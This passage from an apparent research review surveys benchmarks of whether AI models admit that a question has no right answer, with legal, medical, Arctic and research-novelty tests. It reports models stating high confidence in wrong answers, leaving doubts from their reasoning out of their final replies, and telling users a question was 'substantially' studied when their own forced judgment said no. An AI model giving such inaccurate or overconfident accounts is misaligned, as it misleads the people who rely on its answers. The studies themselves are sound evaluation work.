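| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| d1-ultra | Probabilities | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Probabilities | 56.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Probabilities | 60.8% | 9.5% |
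| GLM 5.3 Flash | Text | 61.6% | 7.0% |
| Mistral Small | Text | 65.1% | 7.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Text | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Text | 85.6% | 2.1% |

A model's accuracy on standard questions poorly predicts its wrong-pick rate. Gemini 3.8 Flash and pplx-decider tie on the standard version of CaseHOLD, but their wrong-pick rates differ by 19 points. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GLM 5.3 Flash both score about 75 percent on that version, and their wrong-pick rates also differ by about 19 points.

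With a decision model, the user can also choose how cautious to be. Instead of accepting pplx-decider's most probable answer, a user can choose "none of these" whenever that option's probability passes some threshold. If the threshold is set so that pplx-decider wrongly abstains as often as Gemini does, its wrong-pick rate falls from 56.5 to about 42 percent, which is still slightly higher than Gemini's.

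Models that write text can also state their confidence, but Demir found this stated confidence much less informative. In a pilot with 1,000 items, GPT-6 Luna gave its confidence with each answer. It picked a holding in 60 percent of the items where none of the offered holdings was right, and its average confidence in those picks was 91 percent.

### What caution costs

A wrong citation may end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention makes a lawyer spend time looking something up. Demir therefore scores a model as *k* times its number of wrong citations plus its number of unnecessary reviews, where *k* is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. A wrong citation is any wrong holding the model picks, whether or not the right one was on the list. An unnecessary review is an abstention on an item whose list included the right holding.

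The published rates are enough to calculate the number of unnecessary reviews and wrong citations for Gemini 3.8 Flash and for Jev, the most cautious model. Gemini got 78.4 percent of the 5,314 items right, or about 4,166, which leaves 1,148 errors. It abstained on 4.2 percent of the 3,644 items that offered a right holding, so 153 of the errors are unnecessary reviews and the other 995 are wrong citations. Jev got 63.9 percent right, and the same calculation gives 955 unnecessary reviews and 963 wrong citations.

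Gemini's total is therefore 995*k* + 153, and Jev's is 963*k* + 955. Jev makes 32 fewer wrong citations but leads to 802 extra reviews, so it is the better choice only when *k* is above about 25.

That figure is surprisingly high for the model with the lowest wrong-pick rate in the study. It is high because Jev is worse than Gemini at choosing the right holding when it is offered. Jev makes 128 fewer wrong picks than Gemini on the items with no right holding, but 96 more on the others. The net difference of 32 is well within the margin of error, and if Jev's true advantage is zero, no value of *k* favours it.

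The result also depends on how often the right holding is missing, and Demir chose that rate. If both models kept the same error rates but half of the items had no right holding, Jev would be the better choice once *k* was a little over 4. If fewer than about a quarter lacked one, Jev would make more wrong citations than Gemini and would not be the better choice at any *k*.

Jev does better than pplx-decider, which makes about 1,363 wrong citations and 66 unnecessary reviews, when *k* is above 2.2. Demir knows of no estimate of *k* for legal research, and argues that lawyers, not the companies that sell the tools, should choose how much risk to accept.

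### A second opinion, and a smaller model

Combining two models works better than switching to a more cautious one. Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider gave the same answer, and otherwise sent the item to a person. On the 3,720 items in this comparison, wrong citations fell from 18.4 to 9.4 percent, while unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0 to 12.7 percent. By Demir's formula, the check is worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least about 1.1 times as bad as a review. It adds only about 1 percent to the cost of running Gemini.

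The 12.7 percent figure understates the human work. Demir counts a flagged item as a review only if the right holding was on the list, but the lawyer would also receive the flagged items whose lists did not include the right holding, and those are the most worth a lawyer's time.

Many law firms cannot send client documents to an outside company, so Demir also tried to reproduce Jev's behaviour in a model that runs on a firm's own computer. Demir trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 10,000 items to match the probabilities Jev gave for each option, without showing it the right answers. Demir trained a second copy on the right answers instead.

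| Model | Accuracy | Wrong-pick rate | False-abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 43.6% | 21.8% | 58.1% |
| Trained on Jev's probabilities | 63.8% | 31.2% | 24.6% |
| Trained on the right answers | 74.9% | 38.1% | 7.2% |
| Jev | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

After 90 minutes of training on one workstation graphics card, the first copy behaved almost exactly like Jev, including in abstaining on a quarter of the answerable items. Its probabilities were slightly better calibrated than Jev's. The copy trained on the right answers was much more accurate but picked a wrong holding more often when none was right. The untrained model picked a wrong holding least often, because it answered "none of these" to most questions.

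### Fictional organs and Arctic research

In September 2026, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave 1,373 medical exam questions to Jev and to OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Each question had four medical answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". For 162 of them, "I don't know" was correct. A hundred of these were about an organ that doesn't exist, and others were malformed, such as those that referred to a missing image. Jev chose "I don't know" for 10.5 percent of the 162, and GPT-6 Sol for 8.6 percent.

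These figures are low partly because the answer key is strict. "None of the above" is a reasonable reply to a question about a fictional organ, and Jev gave it for 38 of the 100, but it is scored as wrong. A fairer measure here is how often a model picked one of the four medical answers on the 277 questions where none of them was right.

| | Jev | GPT-6 Sol, medium reasoning | GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning |
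|---|---|---|---|
| Picked a medical answer when none was right | 57% | 53% | 46% |
| Rejected all four when one was right | 3.0% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Chose "I don't know" when that was correct | 10.5% | 8.6% | 4.3% |

By this measure the models did less badly, but they still answered about half of the questions that had no right medical answer. Jev's caution in the legal test also disappeared. It wrongly rejected 26 percent of the answerable legal items but only 3 percent of the answerable medical ones, so its caution seems to depend on the task. (The medical test used Jev 1.13 and the legal one Jev 1.14.)

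Nobody had told either model that some questions might be unanswerable. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho note that in earlier work by Griot and colleagues, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7 percent of such questions with an ordinary prompt and for 44 to 52 percent with prompts that warned of the possibility. Much of the failure may therefore come from models treating exam questions as answerable by default.

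In a larger medical comparison, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?*, Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in many more models. They replaced the correct answer with "none of the above" in 2,382 questions, and accuracy fell for 21 of 23 models. Even on questions it had originally answered correctly, Jev missed the change about 30 percent of the time. But "none of the above" was the right answer every time it appeared, so a model that always chose it would have scored perfectly. They also added an "abstain" option to unchanged questions. Jev used it for about 4 percent of them, and the accuracy of its remaining answers rose by half a point or less.

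Newer and stronger models do not clearly do better. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at high reasoning effort on 194 questions about Arctic research findings. Each question appeared once with the right answer among the options and once with another wrong answer in its place. The models could always choose "I abstain from answering".

Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. ChatGPT Astra's abstention rate rose from 63 to 74 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 36 to 47 percent. The changes for the other six models were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

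On the Arctic test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's abstention rate rose from 6 to 10 percent when the right answer was missing. On the legal test, it rose from 4 to 62 percent when the right holding was missing. The most likely explanation is that the legal questions included a passage to check the options against, while the Arctic questions came without the research paper. A model that doesn't know the right answer is unlikely to notice that it is missing. But the tests also differed in subject, reasoning effort and the wording of the abstention option, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

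For the same reason, abstaining on an Arctic question is not always a mistake, even when the right answer is on the list. ChatGPT Astra abstained most, and 54 percent of the answers it gave were right, compared with 26 to 38 percent for the other models. Some of the errors may also come from flaws in the test, because AI models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic expert reviewed them.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

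In Demir's study, the models that write text ran at their lowest reasoning setting, except GPT-4o-mini, which has no such setting. The best-known evidence suggests that more reasoning would not lower their wrong-pick rates.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines twenty datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and tests twenty models. The questions fall into six groups: those with no known answer, those with a false premise, those whose answer has changed since the model's training, matters of opinion, those that lack necessary facts, and those whose intent is unclear. For example, a question about how much medicine to give a dog includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

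These questions have no list of options. A model counts as abstaining if it says it doesn't know, expresses uncertainty or points out what is wrong with the question. Another AI model judged whether each reply did so, and its verdicts matched people's labels on 88 percent of a sample.

Models abstained on anywhere from almost none of the unanswerable questions, in a medical dataset with missing facts, to nearly all of them, in a dataset of questions with no known answer. Larger models were hardly better than small ones. Llama 3.1 abstained about as often with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as with 405 billion.

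To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24 percent less on average, and they abstained less even in mathematics and science, where they are strongest. When a problem lacked a necessary fact, they often made one up. Longer reasoning made one model more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

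The models' reasoning often contained doubts that their final answers left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models register internally whether a problem can be solved, but their answers don't state it. Some of the problem may therefore lie in reporting rather than recognition. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt describing when to abstain increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models.

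The models tested in AbstentionBench, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old, but the finding has held for several newer ones. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning versions of recent open models, including Qwen3 and Olmo 3.1, tend to abstain less well than their ordinary versions. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026), which tests models on instructions to robots, GPT-5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning levels. When GPT-6 Sol reasoned in the medical exam, it picked more medical answers to questions that had no right one, although it also chose "I don't know" slightly more often.

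Reasoning seems to help, however, when a model has a text to check. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) gave models a passage from a court opinion or a brief and the page it cited, and asked whether the page supported the passage. In the hardest items, Verma changed only the page number, so the cited page came from the right case but usually discussed something else. With no reasoning, GPT-5.4 caught 49 percent of these errors in court opinions and 64 percent in briefs. With high reasoning, it caught 60 percent and 82 percent, without raising more false alarms. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with Verma's answer key only 84 to 88 percent of the time.

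Demir's test falls between these two kinds because the model is given a passage to read but not the judgment that the passage cites. The other studies don't show whether more reasoning would raise or lower the wrong-pick rates in Demir's table, but rerunning the same items at a higher reasoning setting would answer this.

### A missing option is not a reserved question

In all 1,670 of Demir's altered items, the citing judge had attributed a definite holding to the earlier case, and Demir had removed that holding from the list of answers. "None of these" was therefore correct only because the holding was missing from the list, not because the law was unsettled. The Arctic questions are similar, since each has an answer in a published paper.

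A reserved question is different because even a complete list of the court's holdings would not contain the answer. Suppose a test on the invented appeal asks whether the court held that a text message is written notice, that it is not, or neither. A model could reach "neither" as it would on CaseHOLD, by noticing that no option fits. But sentence 6 mentions text messages and written notice together, which could mislead a model that misses the words "for another case". No CaseHOLD item has this trap. A high wrong-pick rate suggests that a model may force an answer onto an open question, but a low rate is weak evidence that it can recognise one.

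The robot study suggests that models may notice when something is missing more easily than when something is left open. The six models it tested abstained 41 percent of the time when an instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but only 3 percent of the time when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

An abstention can also be right for the wrong reason. "I can't tell whether text messages count" might mean that the court left the point open, or that the model failed to understand the judgment. Reading the judgment more carefully would help the customer only in the second case. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether 18 models could make a related distinction, between a question with no definite answer and one too hard for the model. On questions that required a lot of knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash had an F1 of 72 percent for identifying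 those with no definite answer, but only 29 percent for saying when a question was too hard for it.

Reasoning often made this worse. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 85 percent for recognising its own limits, and the reasoning version scored zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that models trained for strong reasoning tend to treat their own failures as faults in the question. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty*, found the same tendency in older models. Llama 3 70B identified 97 percent of the ambiguous questions, but only 39 percent of the questions it called ambiguous were. A model with this tendency might tell a customer that a court had left a point open when the judgment was merely difficult.

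One part of the medical study does test whether a model can recognise that a text leaves a question open. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho gave the models 500 abstracts of medical papers without their conclusions, each with a research question to answer "yes", "no" or "maybe". They defined "maybe" as inconclusive or mixed evidence in the abstract. Of the 55 abstracts that experts had labelled "maybe", Jev identified 15 and GPT-6 Sol identified 14, although Jev got about 85 percent of the "yes" and "no" questions right. Both models were correct on 78 percent of all the abstracts, the same as a single human annotator. But the annotator's macro-F1 was 0.72 and each model's was 0.65, so the annotator was probably better at recognising inconclusive evidence.

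## Tests on questions that research has not settled

The multiple-choice tests above usually let a model say that no option fits. People who ask a chatbot for advice rarely offer that option. A researcher who asks whether anyone has studied an idea, or a patient who asks whether a treatment works, may expect a yes or a no. The accurate answer may be that research hasn't settled the question, because nobody has done the study or because the existing studies are too weak.

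### Has anyone studied this?

*Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) is the most direct measurement of whether models' answers mention, unprompted, that a question is open. Zyskind drew 40 research questions from the abstracts of highly rated papers accepted by the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) for 2026. None of the papers had a public version before July 2026, so the six models tested had not seen them in training. The models could search for earlier papers, but the search excluded the paper that answered the question and anything that appeared after the conference's submission deadline.

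Each model answered every question twice, in separate sessions. In the ordinary version, the user said they were about to start a project and asked, "Has the following research question already been studied?" In the forced version, the model had to reply YES or NO and give a probability that someone had studied the question. It also received the papers it had found in the ordinary version, so both answers relied on the same evidence.

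Two AI models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then labelled each ordinary answer. An "open" answer says that nobody has studied the question and describes earlier work consistently with that. A "studied" answer says that somebody has. The remaining answers are "hedged". They call the question partly studied, call it open but describe earlier work that covers most of it, or leave its status unclear. The reporting gap here is the percentage of forced answers that are NO minus the percentage of ordinary answers labelled "open".

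GPT-6 Astra classified 98 percent of the questions as unstudied but stated this plainly in only 8 percent of its ordinary answers (3 of 40), a gap of 90 percentage points. One question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share. GPT-6 Sol's ordinary answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." When required to answer whether the question had been studied, it answered NO and gave a 30 percent probability of earlier study.

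Zyskind repeated the test with one fixed list of papers per question, in case the gap arose because the models had found different papers. The table shows the results of both versions in percent and the gaps in percentage points. Because of rounding, some gaps differ slightly from the difference between the percentages shown.

| Model | Judged unstudied, own search | Plainly said so | Gap | Judged unstudied, shared papers | Plainly said so | Gap |
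|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98 | 8 | 90 | 95 | 30 | 65 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 38 | 62 | 100 | 57 | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92 | 35 | 57 | 82 | 38 | 45 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 48 | 30 | 85 | 42 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98 | 68 | 30 | 98 | 75 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100 | 70 | 30 | 95 | 72 | 22 |

The gap persists for every model, so it can't come only from differences in search results. The shared lists came from Astra's own searches, yet Astra's gap fell by 25 points. Something about searching and answering in one session seems to make Astra hedge more.

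Models are much clearer about questions that someone has answered. Zyskind built "ladders" of questions from published papers. Each ladder starts with a question that a paper answers, followed by versions that change one core part, change two, or move the question to a distant field. When the answering paper was available, the six models plainly said in 88 to 100 percent of ordinary answers that the original question had been studied.

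### What makes the answers hedge

Closely related earlier work is one cause of hedged answers. Zyskind gave the models open ladder questions with four papers, then replaced the most closely related paper with one that shared only the topic. Hedged answers fell from 61 to 33 percent, though the models judged the questions open more than 90 percent of the time with either set of papers. Astra's hedging fell from 70 to 18 percent. The swap had far less effect on the three Claude models, perhaps because they remembered most of the removed papers. Across all six models, the swap cut hedging by 47 percentage points when the model didn't remember the removed paper and by 14 when it did.

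The effect was smaller on the questions from accepted papers. The models hedged in 54 percent of answers with the full list, 55 percent after Zyskind removed a random, less closely related paper, and 43 percent after Zyskind removed the closest one. With the margin of error, the 12-point difference between the two removals ranges from 3 to 20 points.

The wording of the request seems to matter even more. Of five phrasings that Zyskind tried, "Is this research question novel?" produced the largest gaps, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet. In a separate test on 30 open questions, Astra's ordinary answers plainly described the question as open 3 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent when the user asked which published studies had addressed the question and what they found. Sonnet went from 47 to 90 percent. A gap of 90 points therefore describes how Astra responds to one kind of request,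 not a fixed property of the model.

More capable models have larger gaps. Zyskind gave 22 models identical questions and papers and compared their gaps with their scores on a public index of capability. The correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order on both. More capable models also made more accurate judgments (0.65). That alone would widen the gap, because a model that mistakes open questions for studied ones has little to leave unreported. But on the questions from accepted papers, more capable models also said "open" less often (−0.75), so better judgment is only part of the explanation. Among the 16 current models, the correlation between capability and gap is weaker, at 0.59, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.89.

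### Overstating what a paper did

Zyskind also checked what the answers said about individual papers. A grader scored how much of the question each cited paper covered, from 0 (unrelated) to 4 (answers it). A 3 meant that the paper differed from the question in one core part, such as the method or the outcome measured, and a 2 meant that it differed in several. When an answer described a paper as a 3 or 4 and the grader gave it 2 or less, the claim counted as wrong.

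On the questions from accepted papers, 34 of 43 such "near-match" claims were wrong. When Zyskind asked the models to check those papers separately, usually with the full text, they rejected 31 of the 34. They did about as well on ladder questions with two changed parts or a distant field, rejecting 120 of 138 wrong claims. They also kept 230 of 245 correct claims on questions with one changed part, so they weren't rejecting everything.

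GPT-6 Astra graded the answers and was also one of the six models tested, which is a weakness. With Astra's answers excluded, the other five models still rejected 25 of 28 wrong claims.

### The rebuilt answer

Zyskind's remedy is to assemble the answer from parts that the model gets right. A template states the forced judgment, uses the model's paper check to explain what the closest paper leaves unanswered, and lists the other papers as related work. The share of Astra's answers that plainly called the question open rose from 8 to 95 percent. With the shared papers, the average for all six models rose from 52 to 92 percent. Asking a model to state its judgment first raised the average to only 63 percent, because the rest of the answer often described the question as mostly answered.

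The template itself produces part of the gain, because an answer that opens with "no" will nearly always be labeled "open" if nothing later contradicts it. With shared papers, the rebuilt share matched the forced judgments exactly for every model. The rebuilt answers also repeat the models' mistakes. Opus wrongly judged 15 percent of these questions to be studied, and Fable 18 percent.

It is also unclear whether the rebuilt answers lead to better decisions. Zyskind had other AI models read each answer and advise the researcher; no human researchers took part. After a hedged or "studied" answer, 84 percent of their recommendations were to go ahead but explain how the project differs from earlier work, compared with 23 percent after an open answer. With the rebuilt answers, those rates became 58 and 40 percent, so the overall rate barely changed, from 52 to 49 percent. With a different pair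 of AI readers, the overall rate fell from 70 to 39 percent.

### Is "partly studied" sometimes a fair answer?

Someone about to spend a year on a project needs to know whether anyone has done the same study and what the closest paper is. "Partly studied" can therefore be a good answer, and several of Zyskind's results suggest that the hedged answers are informative. Models hedge less when the closest paper disappears, and their hedging also tracks how much they think a project would add. They plainly called a question open in 9 percent of answers when they gave it a novelty grade of 2 out of 5, and in 73 percent when they gave it a 4. The models may be answering how new a question is when the user has asked whether anyone has studied it.

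Astra's wrong claims about papers can't explain most of its hedging. In 37 of its 40 answers, Astra failed to say plainly that the question was open, but by subtraction it made only 6 of the 34 wrong near-match claims. At least 31 of those 37 answers therefore contained no such error. In those, Astra may have combined several papers that each covered part of the question, or it may just have been vague.

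The AI readers also seem to have understood the hedged answers fairly well. Their estimates of the chance that someone had already studied the question averaged only 4 points above the answering model's own, and one of 240 answers led a reader to recommend dropping the project.

Still, "Yes—substantially" was a bad answer to the question about personal information. The paper that GPT-6 Sol cited tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history, and GPT-6 Sol agreed once it had read the full text. A fair answer of "partly studied" would specify which part had been studied. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about the automatic checks that AI research systems use to filter out old ideas. One check caught all 380 disguised copies of published papers but also rejected 96 percent of 400 ideas that researchers later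 published in some form. Another check, which compared proposals with earlier work claim by claim, caught 367 of the copies and rejected 1.5 percent of the 400 ideas.

The "hedged" label hides this difference, because it groups a careful "nobody has done this, but one paper comes close" with a false "mostly done" whenever the labellers think the description of earlier work goes too far. This judgment is subtle, and the two AI labellers agreed on only 78 percent of answers to the accepted-paper questions with shared papers, compared with 87 percent of answers overall. If all of the disputed 22 percent were really open answers, the average share of open answers would rise from 52 to 74 percent, and the average gap would fall from 40 to 18 points. An average gap would therefore remain even in the worst case, but the 22-point gaps for Sonnet and Luna might disappear. This calculation assumes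 that the labellers were right whenever they agreed, which nobody has checked against human readers.

### What acceptance proves about novelty

Zyskind treats the 40 questions as open because reviewers accepted the papers that answer them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because COLM's *Review Guidelines* do not make novelty a separate requirement. They list five strengths for reviewers to weigh, including strong experiments, practical impact, ambition and clarity. Ambitious work is supposed to go beyond the problems that people currently study, but weakness on one of the five is not an immediate reason to reject a paper.

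Conferences sometimes accept papers despite reviewers' doubts about novelty. Liu and colleagues collected 160 submissions to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, where a reviewer said that an earlier paper had already established one of the contributions. ICLR had accepted 62 of them. Reviewers can also disagree because they judge different parts of a paper. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (2025) describes a submission whose reviewers reached opposite conclusions because half considered the method and others considered the application.

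It is also hard to prove that an "open" label is correct. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of AI peer reviewers, points out that a claim of novelty counts as supported whenever a search finds nothing close, whereas a claim that something is old needs a specific earlier paper. Zyskind's checks found no paper with an answer in the lists the models received, but they could have missed a study outside those lists.

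If a few of the 40 questions had been studied, the accuracy figures would change. Opus, which classified 22 percent of them as studied, might score higher. The reporting gap would stay the same, because it is measured by comparing two answers from the same model, without the answer key. An incorrect key therefore can't explain why Astra answers NO when forced to answer but avoids giving that answer in conversation.

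### No evidence of an effect, and evidence of no effect

A question can also stay open after researchers have studied it. During the COVID pandemic, a trial compared two policies for pupils and staff who had been in contact with an infected person at school: isolating at home for ten days, or coming in and taking a test every day. The rate of confirmed infections with symptoms under daily testing was 0.96 times the rate under isolation. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, ran from 0.75 to 1.22, so daily testing might have cut these infections by a quarter or raised them by more than a fifth.

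This is *no evidence of an effect*. The data don't show that either policy is better, but they don't rule out a difference that would matter to a school. *Evidence of no effect* would need a much narrower interval. If a larger trial gave an interval from 0.97 to 1.03, a head teacher could reasonably conclude that the choice makes almost no difference to infections.

Researchers can test directly whether a meaningful effect is absent. They first choose the largest difference that would be too small to matter, say 10 percent either way. They then run two tests, one to rule out a larger increase and one to rule out a larger decrease, and claim "no meaningful effect" only if both succeed. The school trial would fail both. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, used such tests to support their own claims that an effect was absent, because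 a non-significant result alone can't distinguish a small effect from an imprecise measurement.

The trial found daily testing "non-inferior", meaning it ruled out an increase larger than a margin the researchers had chosen. For infections with symptoms, "probably not much worse" is therefore a fair summary, but "no difference" would overstate the result.

People so often mistake a lack of evidence for proof of a "no" that the statisticians Altman and Bland wrote a short article against it in 1995, "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) calls it the most dangerous error in reading trials. Missing evidence can still justify a "no" if the source is complete. If Ana isn't on a full list of a school's pupils, she isn't a pupil there, but her absence from a list of prizewinners doesn't show that. *When Absence Is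 Evidence* (2026) describes a test of whether models use the completeness of the evidence to decide if missing support means "no" or "unknown".

### Matching the conclusions of systematic reviews

The school trial is one of the sources in MedEvidence, a benchmark introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025). A systematic review collects the studies on a medical question and weighs them together. Polzak and colleagues took 284 conclusions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for careful reviews. They gave 24 models the studies behind each conclusion, but not the review, and asked how an outcome under one treatment compared with the same outcome under another. The models could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" or "insufficient data". "Uncertain effect" means that the reviewers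 analysed the data but could not reach a conclusion, and "insufficient data" means that they had too little data to analyse.

The best model, DeepSeek V3, got 62 percent right, and GPT-4.1 got 60 percent. Models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower", somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", where every model did poorly. Even the models with more than 40 percent accuracy rarely chose "uncertain effect" and often confused it with "no difference".

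The question about school testing shows the typical direction of the error. It covered all positive tests, with or without symptoms. The Cochrane reviewers considered the effect uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3 quoted the confidence interval for infections with symptoms and answered "no difference". The other 23 models also got the question wrong.

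The answer key makes some of this confusion worse. Polzak and colleagues' annotators labelled a conclusion "no difference" whether the review reported "no difference" or "no significant difference". But a review can find no significant difference because it has too little data. Another question that all 24 models got wrong concerned two trials of whether a drain after surgery prevents a build-up of fluid. DeepSeek V3 answered "uncertain effect" on the grounds that the trials conflicted. The answer in the key is "no difference", because the reviewers had pooled the trials and found no significant overall difference. It's hard to say that DeepSeek V3 was wrong without knowing how wide the pooled confidence interval was.

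The school-testing item does not have this problem, because the reviewers themselves said the result was inconclusive. Items like it are better evidence that models treat uncertainty as a null result.

Polzak and colleagues also conclude that models lack scepticism about weak studies. One of their reasons is that DeepSeek V3 scored 92 percent when every study agreed with the review's conclusion and 41 percent when none did. They decided whether a study agreed by having DeepSeek V3 answer the question from that study alone, so this comparison is partly circular. Their other evidence is stronger. All the models did better when the reviewers had more confidence in the evidence, and telling the models to grade each study did not remove this pattern and lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20 points. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) found a related weakness in a test on 81 meta-analyses,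 which are statistical summaries of many studies. When they included false evidence among the sources, every model worked it into a coherent but wrong conclusion.

Zyskind's main result, that models nearly always recognise an open question when asked directly, does not extend to MedEvidence. Polzak and colleagues also asked directly and listed "uncertain effect" as an answer, but the models still missed it. Finding out whether a study exists is probably easier than deciding whether a set of studies is good enough to settle a question. The MedEvidence models date from 2025 or earlier, but the newer GPT-6 Sol also missed most of the inconclusive abstracts in the medical test described above.

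### When the model has to find the evidence

In more recent tests, the model has to search for the studies as well. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) gave four open models 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Cochrane rates the certainty of its evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The scoring required the wording of each answer to match that rating: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

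When the models could find the review itself, their average scores were high, between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. Their most common error was wording that did not match the certainty of the evidence, which occurred in 19 to 33 percent of answers. The wording was too strong in 78 percent of those cases, so 15 to 26 percent of all answers sounded firmer than the evidence allowed. These errors barely affect the average scores because wording counts for one point out of ten to twelve.

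Answers from models that had read the review failed 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for models that never retrieved it. When Gumus hid the reviews and limited the search to earlier studies, average scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57. Repeating a stated level of certainty seems much easier for a model than working one out. An AI judge graded the answers, and physicians had not yet finished reviewing Gumus's scoring rules.

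In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, built from more than 9,000 Cochrane reviews. They split each conclusion into single facts, checked which of a model's facts the review supported and which of the review's facts the model included, and combined the two in an F1 score. The best of eight systems scored 0.337 when the reviews were hidden. Consumer products such as Google's AI Overview, which could open the reviews, scored between 0.36 and 0.52. These scores don't separate uncertain conclusions from settled ones, and a model can lose points by leaving out a detail as well as by getting the evidence wrong.

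Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 open models for something like Zyskind's gap. The models were given short medical claims, without the studies behind them, and asked how strong the evidence was for each. Their stated grades were no better than chance, but a simple statistical tool trained on their internal activity could recover the correct grade better than chance in every model.

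Most of the recoverable signal came from the wording of the claims, so it is weak evidence that the models had unreported knowledge of the grade. The tool also stopped working when Tayebi Arasteh moved it to new medical topics or to a different grading system, as one would expect if it had learned how certain sources phrase things. Zyskind's evidence for unreported knowledge is stronger because the models in that study gave the right judgment themselves when asked.

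## Tests on laws, contracts and policies that are ambiguous on purpose

The research questions in the last section were open because nobody had good enough evidence. Laws, contracts and policies also contain questions that the drafters chose not to answer, and more evidence won't settle those. Drafters rarely mark these questions as open, whereas a court does when it reserves one.

### Why drafters leave matters open

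One reason people write ambiguous text on purpose is to reach a compromise, since each side can read a vague phrase in its own way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes legislators doing this, and *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes diplomats doing it.

Drafters also leave room for cases they can't foresee. Chinese criminal law usually punishes theft in a dwelling more severely than ordinary theft. Luo, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask in *Automating Legal Interpretation with LLMs* whether a school dormitory, a tent or a motorhome is a dwelling. Courts decide this case by case.

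Drafters may also leave the decision to someone else. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, compared ministers' promises in the Greek parliament with the text of three laws, on public contracts, labour protection and civil protection. The most common outcome was that the law left the matter to a later ministerial decision, so the promise was neither kept nor broken.

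A summary of the US Sentencing Guidelines can lose their ambiguity. The guidelines increase a robber's sentence if the robber "physically restrained" a victim, which they define as forcible restraint "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) recounts *United States v. Deleon*, in which a robber pointed a gun at a cashier. A federal appeals court held that this was physical restraint because the cashier had no choice but to stay put.

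Suppose a summary written before that ruling had said, "The sentence goes up if the robber ties, binds or locks up the victim." It would have turned three examples into a complete list, and a lawyer relying on it would have told the robber that the increase didn't apply. "The sentence goes up if the robber stops the victim from leaving" would have been the opposite mistake, because it settles a question that the definition leaves to judges. Keeping the words "such as" would have avoided both mistakes.

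### How one reading replaces several

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it *ambiguity collapse* when a model gives only one reading of a term that has several legitimate ones. They include terms with separate meanings ("harm" can be physical, emotional or reputational) and terms with no clear cutoff, such as "tall".

In their account, the process begins with an underspecified request, such as a manager asking which applicant is the most "qualified" without saying whether that means productivity, leadership or fitting in with the team. The model fills the gap with the meaning its training makes most salient. Training has also rewarded confident answers over hedged ones, and the software around the model often accepts only a single label. The manager then sees a name and an explanation, with no sign that another reading would have produced a different name.

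A 2023 Iowa law banned school library books that depict "sex acts", and one school district asked ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. The Bible is a borderline case because some of its passages allude to sex acts, but a "yes" or "no" answer does not show this.

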